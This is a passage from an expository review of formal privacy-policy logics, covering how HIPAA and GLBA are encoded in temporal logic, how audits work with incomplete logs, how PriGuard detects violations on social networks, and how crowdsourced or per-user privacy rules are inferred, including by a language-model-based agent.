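The same team's shorter paper, *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (2010), has an example of each from HIPAA. A positive norm lets a hospital or doctor disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm lets them disclose psychotherapy notes only if the patient has authorised it. Suppose Alice's psychiatrist wants to send her psychotherapy notes to her family doctor for treatment. The positive norm permits this, because the notes are health information. But if Alice has not authorised the disclosure, the negative norm is false, so the whole right-hand side is false and the psychiatrist may not send them.

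In this formula, a prohibition therefore always overrides a permission, and DeYoung and colleagues found that this matched the intent of both laws they studied. Exceptions go inside the norm they belong to. HIPAA lets the therapist who wrote the notes use them for treatment without authorisation, so the negative norm requires that either the patient has authorised the use or the therapist is using their own notes for treatment. An exception to a positive norm narrows what it permits. For example, a hospital may report suspected domestic abuse, but only if it informs the victim.

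The formula also applies to each attribute separately. If a letter contains both Alice's phone number and her diagnosis, the sender needs permission for both.

### A bank shares Alice's income

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) is an American law on financial privacy. In *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018), one of its requirements serves to show how well the theory fits real laws. Financial institutions must notify consumers if they share their nonpublic personal information with companies outside their own group, and they may do so before or after the sharing. As a negative norm this becomes:

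```
inrole(p1, institution) ∧ ¬inrole(p2, affiliate(p1))
    ∧ inrole(q, consumer(p1)) ∧ npi(t)
        →  once send(p1, q, notice)  ∨  eventually send(p1, q, notice)
```

The first two lines are the description θ, in which the sender is a financial institution, the recipient is not one of its affiliates, the subject is its customer and the attribute is nonpublic personal information (`npi`). The last line is the temporal condition ψ, where `once` means "at some earlier time" and `eventually` means "at some later time".

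Suppose Alice's bank tells an outside broker her income on 1 March and has never sent her a notice. If the bank sends her one on 10 March, the four conditions in θ hold on 1 March and `eventually` is true, so the history complies. If the bank closes in June without sending one, neither `once` nor `eventually` is true on 1 March, so the history violates the norm.

But nobody could have established this violation in April, because the notice might still have come. A duty to do something "eventually" has no deadline, so no unfinished history can violate it. A bank that kept postponing the notice could never be proved in breach.

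The "before or after" wording is also risky as a guide to the law. In the FTC's *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, an outline by the American consumer-protection regulator, institutions must give notice and an opportunity to opt out before they disclose the information, apart from specific exceptions. DeYoung and colleagues formalise the clause of GLBA that contains the opt-out. Slightly simplified, it is:

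```
at time x:
inrole(p1, institution) ∧ ¬inrole(p2, affiliate(p1))
    ∧ inrole(q, consumer(p1)) ∧ npi(t)
        →  (q has sent p1 no opt-out)
             since
           (p1 sent q a notice at some time y, and x ≥ y + c)
```

The word `since` means that the second statement was true at some point and the first has been true from then until now. The number c is the time a customer must have to respond. The clause does not specify it, but without it a bank could send a notice and disclose the data a minute later. If c is 30 days, the rule gives these results for four histories:

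| Notice to Alice | Alice opts out | Bank sends her income to the broker | Result under the opt-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | no | 10 April | complies |
| 1 March | 20 March | 10 April | violation: she opted out |
| 1 March | no | 11 March | violation: she had only 10 days |
| 10 March | no | 1 March | violation: no earlier notice |

All four histories satisfy the "before or after" norm. The opt-out rule also concerns only the past, so a program can detect a violation at the moment of sending, or refuse to send.

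Read literally, the formula lets silence after a new notice override an earlier opt-out. If Alice opts out in February and the bank sends a new notice about the same disclosure on 1 March, her silence after that notice is enough to make the disclosure lawful in April. Fixing this weakness would require adding a condition that she has never opted out, or has since changed her mind.

### What the older policy languages lacked

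Barth and colleagues compared their logic with three existing frameworks. Role-based access control (RBAC) gives each job role a set of permissions, such as reading patient files. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a language in which websites could describe their data practices. The Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL) was for privacy rules within organisations. The norms in the 2006 logic instead focus on who the information is about, how it is passed on, and what the subject and the users did earlier or do later.

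DeYoung and colleagues write that role-based languages lack data attributes and temporal operators, and that P3P is only for websites and has no general temporal operators either. They also say EPAL can attach an obligation to a permission, but only as a symbol without a defined meaning. A bank could add the label "notify customer" to a disclosure, but the language does not define which later events would fulfil it.

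A programmer could work around this by storing a flag for "has not opted out" and making the permission depend on it. But the rules for setting and clearing the flag would be in another program, so nobody could check them by examining the policy.

### Weak and strong compliance

An agent deciding whether to send a message knows only the history so far, but its policy may contain duties about the future. Barth and colleagues defined two standards for this decision, which Datta, Blocki and colleagues summarise in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. An action is weakly compliant if it meets all the policy's present requirements. It is strongly compliant if, in addition, the history could continue in at least one way that satisfies the whole policy.

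The two standards agree when the "before or after" norm is the only one, because the bank can always send the notice later. They can differ once there is a second norm. Suppose the bank may write to a customer only if she has never told it to stop writing. Alice told it to stop in January, before it had sent her a notice. On 1 March the broker asks for her income.

Sending the income is weakly compliant because the notice can still come later and the norm about writing to customers does not apply to a message to the broker. But the disclosure creates a duty to notify Alice, and the bank is no longer allowed to write to her. Every continuation breaks one of these two norms, so the action is not strongly compliant and the bank should refuse. If the bank had sent Alice a notice in December, the same disclosure would have been strongly compliant.

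Weak compliance takes less computation to check because a program does not have to search through possible futures. The program separates what each norm requires now from what it requires later, checks the present part, and carries the rest forward to the next step. Datta and colleagues extend this approach to richer policies and prove that their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the log.

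To check strong compliance, a program must determine whether any future satisfies all the remaining requirements together. In propositional temporal logic, which has no variables for people or messages, this problem is PSPACE-complete. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, so each added norm can make the check much slower. With variables that range over an unlimited number of people and messages, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. The 2006 paper specified its norms in the logic with variables, but its enforcement covered only the propositional part, as *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) points out.

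Even strong compliance establishes only that some sequence of actions would satisfy the policy, not that the agent can bring it about. The bank may have lost Alice's address, for example. *Formalizing Privacy Laws for License Generation and Data Repository Decision Automation* (2019) describes related work in which Barth and colleagues also formalised usefulness, requiring that agents have strategies for achieving certain outcomes. Without such a requirement, a hospital could satisfy most privacy rules by never sending anything, but it would be unable to treat patients.

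### Two whole laws in logic

Barth and colleagues encoded five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA as a demonstration. DeYoung and colleagues later encoded what they believed were all the requirements in both laws about transmitting information, 84 clauses of HIPAA and 15 of GLBA. Their encoding takes up about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. They left out sections that do not regulate particular transmissions, such as one requiring government agencies to set security standards for banks.

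The two laws have opposite defaults. HIPAA is default-deny, meaning that it forbids any disclosure that no positive norm permits. It has 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. GLBA has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no positive norms. Under the general formula, this would forbid every disclosure, so DeYoung and colleagues added one positive norm that is always true, which makes GLBA default-allow. An agent that handled both Alice's medical and financial records would need a different default for each.

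DeYoung and colleagues point out that some HIPAA clauses also fit contextual integrity better than a view of privacy as individual control. For example, a hospital may disclose a patient's information for treatment without her consent, and may refuse her access to her own records if seeing them would endanger someone.

The existing logic could not express either law in full, so the team built a new one, PrivacyLFP. Two of its three main additions are purposes and clock time. Purposes are arranged in a hierarchy, so that a blood test counts as treatment. Clock time is needed because basic temporal logic represents only the order of events. For example, GLBA requires banks to send their customers a privacy notice every year. The team writes this rule as "at each moment, a notice will follow within 365 days unless the customer leaves first." Because missing the deadline is a definite violation,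 a bank can no longer postpone the notice forever without breaking the rule.

The remaining addition is self-reference, which only one clause of GLBA needs. A company that receives data from a bank may pass it on to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The clause therefore depends on what the whole law permits, including the clause itself. Usually the program can resolve this by checking the bank's direct disclosure against the other norms. But suppose two banks have each received Alice's income from the other, and both want to send it to a marketing firm. Each may do so only if the other may, so permitting both and forbidding both are each consistent with the law. DeYoung and colleagues choose the reading that permits both, known as the greatest fixed point, because they think a formalisation should not add prohibitions to the law.

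While writing this clause in logic, the team also found what they consider a loophole. Suppose the bank sends Alice's income to the broker, and the broker lawfully passes it to a marketing firm. The clause restricts companies that received the data from a financial institution, so if the broker is not a financial institution, the marketing firm can send Alice's income to anyone. The team proposes extending the clause to any company whose data originally came from a financial institution, however many others have handled it since.

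They could not resolve every ambiguity. HIPAA lets a hospital give information to a public health authority to control a disease, but does not make clear whether the authority may then use it for something else. Limiting all later uses to the original purpose would protect patients better, but it could cause practical problems. If a doctor sends a blood sample to a laboratory and forgets to list billing as a purpose, the laboratory cannot charge for the analysis and might not complete it.

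This work requires people who understand both law and logic, and they have to repeat it for each new law. *Privacy Checklist* (2024) argues that expert annotation is costly and that this whole line of formal research failed to scale because legal documents are so complex. PrivacyLFP shows that experts can encode the transmission rules of two long statutes, but not that a hospital or an individual could afford to do the same for their own rules.

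### Auditing with an incomplete log

Even when a law is written in logic, a program needs facts to apply it. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if the hospital suspects a crime, but its database is unlikely to record that suspicion. Datta distinguishes "black-and-white" concepts, such as who sent a message and in what role, from "grey" ones, such as purposes and beliefs. DeYoung and colleagues found that nearly all HIPAA clauses and half of the GLBA clauses involve a purpose or a belief.

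*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for this situation, called reduce. It marks each basic statement as true, false or unknown. A statement can be unknown because it needs human judgement, concerns the future, or depends on a database that is not available. The algorithm evaluates as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest as a shorter policy, called the residual.

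One of their examples is a simplified HIPAA rule. A hospital or doctor may send a patient's health information to someone only if the recipient is her doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if she consented earlier. Suppose Alice's clinic has sent her diagnosis to three recipients, and no purpose is on record for any of them:

| Recipient | Is Alice's doctor | Purpose is treatment | Alice consented earlier | Output of reduce |
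|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Brown | true | unknown | false | "the purpose was treatment" |
| Insurer | false | unknown | true | true (no violation) |
| Acme | false | unknown | false | false (violation) |

The missing purpose matters only for Dr Brown, because the insurer has Alice's consent and Acme fails both alternatives whatever the purpose was. An auditor therefore has to answer one question instead of three. The program runs again on the residual when the auditor answers it or when the log grows.

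Garg and colleagues prove that each run ends, that the residual contains only statements whose value is unknown, and that every later version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual. To prove that each run ends, they had to restrict the language. A rule about all messages covers infinitely many possible ones, and a program that tried them all would never finish. Each "for all" must therefore come with a condition that limits it to finitely many cases, such as the messages the clinic has sent. They also left out self-reference, since HIPAA does not need it.

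The algorithm is meant for audits after the event, but Datta and colleagues also expect agents to use it before they act. The agent adds the planned message to a copy of the log and runs the algorithm on it. The output is true, false or a list of conditions that the agent still has to confirm. If Alice's agent were about to send her diagnosis to Dr Brown, the only condition left to confirm would be his purpose, and the agent could ask him.

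Much of the work remains for people. DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much effort an auditor would need for each disclosure:

| Audit effort per disclosure | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A small amount, by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| A large amount, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

These figures assume that organisations standardise their messages and procedures. A bank's lawyers could approve a single annual notice for all customers, so nobody has to read each copy. A hospital could give its information desk access only to directory data, which would fix in advance the purpose of everything the desk discloses. Garg and colleagues instead counted the basic statements within each HIPAA clause. They estimated that a program could decide all of them in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent in another 24. A person still has to decide the rest,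 and one open question about a belief is enough to leave a disclosure undecided.

The automatic part also depends on the accuracy of the records. In this system, senders tag their messages to indicate what they contain, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a tag may be wrong. If a clerk tags Alice's diagnosis as a billing address, the program finds no health information in the message and reports no violation. Alice's rule-based agent has the same weakness.

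Because auditors cannot examine everything, Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns from earlier audits how often to check each kind of disclosure, given the audit budget and the losses that violations cause. They tested the first algorithm, reduce, on the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and report that it can handle logs of realistic size, but the logs were simulated. The test is therefore better evidence of the algorithm's speed than of how many real violations a hospital would catch.

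A later system did reach commercial use, with much simpler rules. Datta describes a policy language called Legalease, inspired by the work on HIPAA, and a program called Grok that labels data and the programs that use it. Microsoft used them to check the software behind advertising on its search engine, Bing. About 200 manual annotations were enough to label 60 per cent of the items in the system. In one sample policy, advertising programs may use an IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) only if it is shortened. Such a rule restricts what a company's programs do with a type of data, and has no roles for sender, recipient or subject. Datta calls the policies in use "quite far" from the flow norms of contextual integrity.

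## Detecting when a post breaks someone's privacy rules

A hospital or bank controls most of what it discloses, so an auditor can look for violations in its log. On a social network, a user's friends also publish information about her, and they have not agreed to her rules. *PRIGUARD* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2016) gives each user a software agent that stores her privacy preferences and checks whether any post breaks them, whoever wrote it. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh's *AI for Privacy* present PriGuard under the heading of explicit ethical agents. It fits Moor's description better than the Delft agents do, because it stores preferences as statements and a reasoning program draws conclusions from them. But its main output is a warning, and people decide how to respond.

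### Preferences as commitments

PriGuard turns each preference into a commitment, a promise from the network to the user. Suppose Alice doesn't want her colleagues at Acme to see posts that reveal where she is. Her agent creates this commitment:

```
C( network;
   alice;
   isColleagueOf(alice, X), isAbout(P, alice), LocationPost(P);
   not canSeePost(X, P) )
```

Semicolons separate its four parts:

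- The debtor makes the promise. Here it is the network.
- The creditor receives the promise. Here it is Alice.
- The antecedent is the condition under which the promise applies: X is Alice's colleague, and P is a post about her that reveals a location.
- The consequent is what the debtor must bring about: X cannot see P.

In *Commitment-Based Privacy Management in Online Social Networks* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2014), an earlier version of the work, a commitment starts as conditional and becomes active once its antecedent is true. If the debtor then fails to bring about the consequent, the commitment is violated.

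A commitment records who owes a duty and to whom, unlike Alice's earlier Rule 2, which forbade a transfer by her own agent. A commitment also describes a class of posts instead of a particular file, so it covers future posts and other people's posts.

A user can also enter a group who should see something. If Alice enters only that her friends can see her photos, her agent creates one commitment, which the network violates if a friend cannot see the photos. Kökciyan and Yolum write that showing the photos to a non-friend would also be a violation, but the query they derive from such a commitment finds only friends who cannot see them. Anyone Alice does not mention is therefore allowed to see the photos by default. To keep strangers out, she also has to enter them as a group who must not see her photos. If someone belongs to both groups, such as a colleague who is also a friend, the agent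 moves that person to the excluded group unless Alice prefers the opposite.

"Promise" overstates what these commitments are, because Alice's agent writes them. The 2014 paper acknowledges that the network remains free to follow its own rules. A reported violation therefore means that the network's behaviour differs from what Alice wants, but not necessarily that the company has broken its word.

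### Bob's photo of Alice

To check a commitment, the program must represent what is happening on the network. PriGuard does this with an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they are related. In PriGuard's ontology, a picture is a kind of medium, a bar is a kind of location, and friends and colleagues are kinds of connection. The ontology also defines some classes by their contents. For example, any post with at least one picture or video counts as a medium post.

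A set of if-then rules describes how the network works and what people can infer from its posts. Kökciyan and Yolum call them norms, but they are not privacy norms in Nissenbaum's sense. They are in Datalog, a rule language that derives new facts from stored ones and guarantees that the derivation ends. Three of them are:

```
canSeePost(M, P)  ←  sharesPost(X, P), hasAudience(P, A), hasMember(A, M)
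isAbout(P, X)     ←  hasMedium(P, M), taggedPerson(M, X)
LocationPost(P)   ←  Post(P), hasMedium(P, M), hasGeotag(M, L)
```

Under the first rule, everyone in a post's audience can see it. Under the second, a post is about anyone tagged in its photo or video. Under the third, a post reveals a location if its photo has a geotag, a location record stored in the image file.

Suppose Alice has posted nothing all week. On Tuesday her friend Bob meets her outside Northside, takes a photo and posts it. He tags Alice, his phone adds the geotag, and his audience includes Carol, who works with Alice at Acme. Call the post p1. Alice's agent now asks the program to check her commitment, which takes five steps:

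1. The program reads the ontology, the network's rules and a small part of the network called a view. The first view contains only Alice and her own posts.
2. It turns the commitment into a violation statement by joining the antecedent to the opposite of the consequent. For Alice this is `isColleagueOf(alice, X), isAbout(P, alice), LocationPost(P), canSeePost(X, P)`.
3. A standard reasoner called Pellet adds every fact that follows from the view, the ontology and the rules.
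4. The program searches the result for values of X and P that make the violation statement true.
5. If it finds any, it reports them. If not, it adds the people connected to those already in the view, along with their posts, and returns to the third step. It stops when it finds a violation or reaches the maximum depth.

The first view contains no posts at all, so the program finds nothing. The second view adds Bob, Carol and p1, and the program can now derive:

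```
1.  isColleagueOf(alice, carol)    stored fact
2.  canSeePost(carol, p1)          Carol is in the audience of p1
3.  isAbout(p1, alice)             the photo in p1 has a tag for Alice
4.  LocationPost(p1)               the photo in p1 has a geotag
```

These four lines match the violation statement when X = carol and P = p1. The agent tells Alice which post breaks her preference, who can see it, and which facts led to this conclusion.

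The search in the fourth step treats missing facts differently from the reasoning before it. Ontologies normally make an open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. A network records who can see a post but not who cannot, so under that assumption the program could never establish that a friend cannot see the post. PriGuard therefore uses SPARQL, a query language that can test whether a fact is absent. This is the same negation as failure that default-deny relies on. *PriGuardTool* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2016), a short demonstration paper, gives the query for a user who hides his location from his friends. Alice's query would differ only in naming colleagues instead.

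Making any one of the four facts false ends the violation. Bob could remove the geotag, take Carol out of the audience or delete the post. Removing Alice's tag would also stop the program from detecting a violation, since it could no longer derive that the post is about her, but Carol would still recognise Alice in the photo. Kökciyan and Yolum similarly say that Facebook's tag approvals reduce the problem without solving it.

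The same check can run before a post goes up, which Kökciyan and Yolum consider ideal. But checking takes a lot of computing resources, so they also suggest running it from time to time, like a virus scan. A single check is not enough because Bob might add the tag a week after posting the photo, when an earlier check would already have found nothing.

### Types of violation

Kökciyan and Yolum classify violations by who causes them and by whether the information is visible directly or only through inference. When Bob posts his photo, someone other than Alice reveals her location, and only through inference, because the post does not state where she was. The type of violation also depends on the preference. If Alice had also asked that nobody see photos of her, the same post would break that preference directly, and the program would not need the geotag rule to detect it.

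| Caused by | Visible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | directly | She wants to keep her photos to herself but shares one with her friends by mistake |
| Alice | by inference | She hides her location but posts a photo with a geotag |
| Someone else | directly | Bob tags her in a public photo, and she wanted no photos of herself online |
| Someone else | by inference | Bob's photo of her outside Northside |

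To see how common such situations are, Kökciyan and Yolum surveyed 330 Facebook users in Turkey. They found that 47 per cent had shared something with the wrong privacy settings and 77 per cent had appeared in someone else's post that would reveal private information about them. For the two types that involve inference, the figures were 99 and 96 per cent. These last figures are much weaker evidence, because they measure how many people could infer something from others' posts, not how many had lost privacy that way. The researchers also recruited respondents through Facebook, and 78 per cent of them were women.

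Kökciyan and Yolum then compared PriGuard with Facebook and two research systems. All of them could handle a user's own direct mistakes. A system by Hu and colleagues lets everyone involved in a photo set rules for it, so it also covers direct disclosures by others, but it makes no inferences. One by Carminati and colleagues makes inferences but checks only the rules of the person who owns the data. Only PriGuard could do both, as a case like Bob's photo requires. The comparison was based on the systems' designs, not on measured detection rates. Facebook avoided the geotag problem by removing geotags from photos, though a landmark in the background can still reveal the place.

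In the paper's example of inference from someone else's post, Dennis shares a photo and tags Charlie in it, and Charlie then posts his own location. Eve, who sees Charlie's post, learns where Dennis is. As with the two harmless messages about Alice's appointment, neither post reveals Dennis's location by itself. PriGuard detects the combination only because it has a rule written for that case.

### What "sound and complete" covers

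Kökciyan and Yolum prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that every violation it reports is real, and complete, meaning that it finds a violation if one exists, provided it may search to the maximum depth. The algorithm stops at the first view that contains a violation, so it may miss others further out. A small change would let it keep widening the view and find them all.

The proof of completeness is that each search finds every match in the current view, and widening the view eventually takes in the whole network, as long as a chain of relationships connects every pair of users. Both proofs also assume that the ontology, the rules and the records of the network are correct, and that each commitment accurately expresses the user's preference. So "real" means real according to the program's knowledge base, which can differ from what happened.

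Even the definitions have a gap. Read literally, they apply a privacy requirement only to posts shared by the requirement's owner, so Bob's photo could not violate one of Alice's requirements. The commitments avoid this by covering every post about her.

The rule for combining two posts shows how a proof can hold while the program gives a wrong answer:

```
isAbout(P1, Y)  ←  sharesPost(X, P1), LocationPost(P1),
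                   sharesPost(Y, P2), hasMedium(P2, M), taggedPerson(M, X)
```

Under one rule, if Y posts a photo of X and X posts a location, the location post is also about Y. The rule has no condition about time, so if Bob posts an old holiday photo of himself with Dan, and Dan checks in at an airport today, the program concludes that Dan's post reveals Bob's location. The algorithm is still sound in the technical sense, because the conclusion follows from the rule.

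The rule can also miss a violation. Kökciyan and Yolum describe it as covering the other people tagged in the photo, but Y is the person who posted the photo. Suppose Bob tags both Alice and Dan in a photo without a geotag, and Dan posts that he is at Northside. The program concludes that Dan's post is about Bob but not that it is about Alice, although Carol can make the same inference about both. Another rule with `taggedPerson(M, Y)` in place of `sharesPost(Y, P2)` would cover Alice.

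A missing relationship has the same effect as a missing rule. If nobody has recorded that Carol and Alice are colleagues, Bob's original photo does not match the violation statement, and the program reports nothing. The program also cannot detect a location from a landmark, because it has no image analysis. It can use such information only if another program supplies it. Someone, or perhaps a language model, has to write any missing rule.

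An assumption that is too broad causes false alarms. The 2014 version tried to represent resharing by treating access to a user's media as transitive, so if Carol could see Bob's media and Bob could see Alice's, Carol could see Alice's too. Friends could see each other's media by default, so in a network where chains of friendship connect everyone, this rule implied that everyone could see everyone's media. Every user who wanted to exclude non-friends would get a warning, even if nobody had reshared anything. The 2016 version instead records who can see each post.

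### Speed on real networks

Kökciyan and Yolum timed the algorithm on five real networks, four from Facebook and one from Google+. In each, they added one public photo that tagged a friend who did not want others to see pictures of her. The program found the violation as soon as its view included her direct connections. They also timed a search of each whole network:

| Network | Users | Relationships | Time with direct connections only | Time with the whole network |
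|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 535 | 5,347 | 5 ms | 30 ms |
| Facebook | 1,035 | 27,783 | 5 ms | 122 ms |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 | 18 ms | 530 ms |
| Facebook | 60,001 | 728,596 | 4 ms | 18.4 s |
| Google+ | 65,328 | 1,435,168 | 19 ms | 25.9 s |

The small searches matter most in practice, since Kökciyan and Yolum state that the program could detect every situation in their survey from direct connections. They also say the running time is proportional to the number of statements in the ontology, but in their figures it grows somewhat faster, from about one microsecond per statement in the smallest network to about four in the largest.

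But only the users and relationships in the networks were real. Each network contained a single test post, far fewer than 65,000 actual users would have written.

### PriGuardTool on Facebook

Tests with real posts were much slower. Kökciyan and Yolum built a web application called PriGuardTool, which they describe more fully in *PriGuardTool: A Web-Based Tool to Detect Privacy Violations Semantically* (2016). A user logs in with her Facebook account and chooses who may and may not see her photos and videos, her locations and the posts that tag her. The tool downloads her data, builds an ontology from it, and lists the posts that break her preferences. It deletes the data when she logs out.

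Three Facebook users each named five people who should not see photos or videos of them. The tool then checked up to 500 of each user's latest posts:

| Estimated friends | Posts checked | Violations found | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 | 123 | 100 | 26 seconds |
| 590 | 500 | 332 | 12 minutes |
| 1,060 | 500 | 237 | 21 minutes |

Checking 500 posts by one person took about 50 times as long as searching the Google+ network with its single post. The computer had less memory and a slightly slower processor than the one in the network tests, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Because checks can take this long, the tool checks only the last three months when a user is waiting and runs longer checks in the background. The three-month checks took at most 77 seconds for these three people.

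The high counts show that the audience for users' posts often differed from the users' stated preferences, but the counts do not measure how many of those posts the users minded.

The friend numbers are estimates because Facebook did not let the application read a user's list of friends. The tool instead counted anyone who had interacted with the user, for example by commenting on a post. For the most active user this gave 1,060 friends, when she had 671. If she had hidden her photos from her friends, the tool could have wrongly reported a violation because a friend of a friend had liked one. Facebook also withheld user-defined groups, such as family, and other people's posts that did not tag the user. Without those posts, the tool cannot detect most violations that depend on combining two people's posts, even though PriGuard has a rule for them. The tool also does not analyse text, so it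 would miss a location revealed by a status message greeting Las Vegas on arrival.

Kökciyan and Yolum suggest running the tool inside the social network, where it would have all the data. The company would then be checking whether it kept its own promises. The tool would also read posts that other people had hidden from the user it runs for, and its warnings could reveal them. For example, if Bob invites Alice's colleagues to her surprise party in a post that names her and the restaurant, the post matches her violation statement, and her agent will alert her to it.

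## Inferring a person's rules from past decisions

PriGuard can check Alice's preferences only once she has entered them, and many people cannot say in advance what they would share with whom. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIDER* that people form these boundaries implicitly, from experience and a sense of risk, and so find them hard to put into words. Written preferences can also mislead. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 307 short privacy statements and 14,682 permission decisions from smartphone users. A large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) matched a user's decisions more often when given that user's statement. But following the statements strictly could be less safe, because users tend to permit too much.

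An agent could instead ask Alice about every request, but Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* that frequent interruptions cause "privacy fatigue", in which people disengage and lose effective control over their data. Saying yes or no to one request is easier than writing a rule, so researchers have tried to derive rules from a limited number of such answers. The answers can come from a community or from one person.

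### Rules from a majority

Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, surveyed American students and recent graduates about sharing information at universities. They generated questions by combining senders, recipients, types of information and transmission principles. One question, for example, asks whether a professor may share a student's grades with the student's teaching assistant in confidence. This produced about 28,000 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,411 by removing those that made little sense. Each of the 451 respondents answered 88 or 89 questions with yes, no or "does not make sense", so about 30 people judged each question.

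If more than half of the answers to a question were yes, the flow became a rule in Datalog. A rule that lets professors tell a student her own grade at her request would look like this:

```
allowed(class, S, R, R, grade, on_request)
    ←  inrole(class, S, professor), inrole(class, R, student)
```

The items in brackets after `allowed` are the context, sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. R appears twice because the student is both recipient and subject. The system denies any information flow that no rule allows.

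A majority of respondents accepted 315 flows and rejected 645. The other 451 had no majority either way, and 36 of them were exact ties. The system treats all 1,096 flows without majority approval as disapproved, so it forbids a flow that split respondents evenly as firmly as one that almost everyone rejected.

A rule can also pass when nearly half of the respondents object to it. If 16 out of 30 people think a professor may tell parents about a student's attendance, the rule allows it for everyone, including the 14 who said no. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues measure such disagreement with a divergence score, which counts how often a respondent's answers differ from the resulting rules. Divergence was lowest when an information flow needed between 40 and 60 per cent approval to be allowed. With a threshold of 66 per cent or more, the average respondent disagreed with the rules on more than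 a third of the questions.

Changing the threshold mostly changes who is dissatisfied. At 66 per cent, few flows pass, and the people who had accepted the most flows disagreed with the rules most often. A low threshold releases information that more cautious people wanted to withhold. The majority's view is a reasonable estimate of a norm, which the researchers wanted, but it predicts Alice's own preferences poorly. The researchers suggest letting individuals choose where the community is divided.

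Rules based on majority answers can also conflict with other majority answers. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues used a theorem prover to check whether the 315 approved rules blocked every disapproved flow, and found that 138 disapproved flows were still allowed. For example, respondents let professors share a student's test result with a teaching assistant but not with other students. A teaching assistant may also be a student, so the rule allows a flow that respondents had rejected. When the researchers assumed that nobody has two roles, all 138 conflicts disappeared.

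They also looked for chains of permitted flows that lead to a forbidden one, and found 59 with the 66 per cent threshold. In one, a teaching assistant may report a struggling student's attendance to a professor, who may report it to the department chair, but only 17 per cent of respondents let the assistant tell the chair directly. Respondents may have wanted the professor to decide whether the chair should know, so this is not necessarily a mistake.

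### One person's decisions as premises

Flemings and colleagues start from a single user's decisions. Their system, ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic), stores each past request with Nissenbaum's five parameters and the user's judgment, "appropriate" or "inappropriate". It handles a new request in four steps:

1. In advance, a language model ranks the possible values of each parameter except the subject, who is always the user.
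2. When a request arrives, the program selects past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. For each selected request, the model finds the levels of the two differing values in the ranking.
4. Fixed rules turn each comparison into a vote to share, a vote to refuse or no vote, and the program counts the votes.

In every ranking, a higher level means more reason to refuse:

| Parameter | Level 1 | Higher levels |
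|---|---|---|
| Information type | least sensitive | more sensitive |
| Sender | most authority to send | less authority |
| Recipient | most trust or authority | less trust or authority |
| Transmission principle | strongest safeguards, most relevant purpose | weaker safeguards, less relevant purpose |

Flemings and colleagues call these rankings ontologies, but they are much simpler than PriGuard's vocabulary. The model must prioritize the user's own decisions. If Alice approved a request from her parents and refused the same request from a friend, the model must put her parents on a more trusted level than the friend. Where her decisions leave gaps, the model uses general norms. In one ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, public, non-personal information was at level 1, contact information at level 4 and medical data at level 6.

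Step 2 limits the comparison to similar situations. For example, Alice may have given a bank her identity number to open an account, but this is little help in deciding whether to send it to a tax official, because the recipient and purpose are different.

The program then applies two entailment rules:

```
past request refused,   level(past) ≤ level(new)   →  vote to refuse
past request approved,  level(new) ≤ level(past)   →  vote to share
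```

A refusal therefore carries over to requests that are at least as serious, and an approval carries over to requests that are no more serious. The agent shares the information if more votes favour sharing, and refuses if more favour refusing. If the votes are tied or there are none, it escalates, meaning it hands the decision back to the user.

### A social security number in both directions

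Flemings and colleagues illustrate the rules with the social security number, which American institutions use to identify people. Some ask for the full number and others for only part of it, typically the last four digits. Suppose Alice's ranking has the partial number at level 3 and the full number at level 4. If everything else about the two requests is the same, there are four cases:

| Past request | Alice's decision | New request | Result |
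|---|---|---|---|
| full number (level 4) | approved | partial number (level 3) | vote to share |
| partial number (level 3) | refused | full number (level 4) | vote to refuse |
| partial number (level 3) | approved | full number (level 4) | no vote |
| full number (level 4) | refused | partial number (level 3) | no vote |

In the last two cases, if no other past request produces a vote, the agent asks Alice. Someone who gives a bank four digits may or may not be willing to give it all nine.

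Each past decision works like a set of general rules. For example, if Alice approved giving a bank her full number to open an account, and refused to give a hospital her partial number for an appointment, the effect is the same as adding:

```
P send(agent, bank, alice, T)
    ←  purpose(open_account), level(T) ≤ level(full_number)
F send(agent, hospital, alice, T)
    ←  purpose(appointment), level(T) ≥ level(partial_number)
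```

Alice's approval of one request does not by itself entail anything about another, although Flemings and colleagues describe this as logical entailment. The argument also needs the premise that anyone who shares an item would share any less sensitive item in the same situation. That premise is plausible on average. Guo and colleagues showed 169 people nine versions of each disclosure, which varied in detail and anonymity. Acceptance fell steadily from 74 per cent for the vaguest anonymous version to 29 per cent for the most detailed version that identified the person.

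The premise can fail for an individual, because sensitivity is not the only thing that matters. If the bank asks which music Alice likes before it opens her account, the first rule permits an answer because her taste in music is less sensitive than her social security number, but Alice might reasonably think the bank has no reason to ask. Similarly, if she refuses to give her clinic a phone number for an appointment because she dislikes calls, that refusal counts as a vote to withhold her diagnosis when the clinic asks for it for the same appointment.

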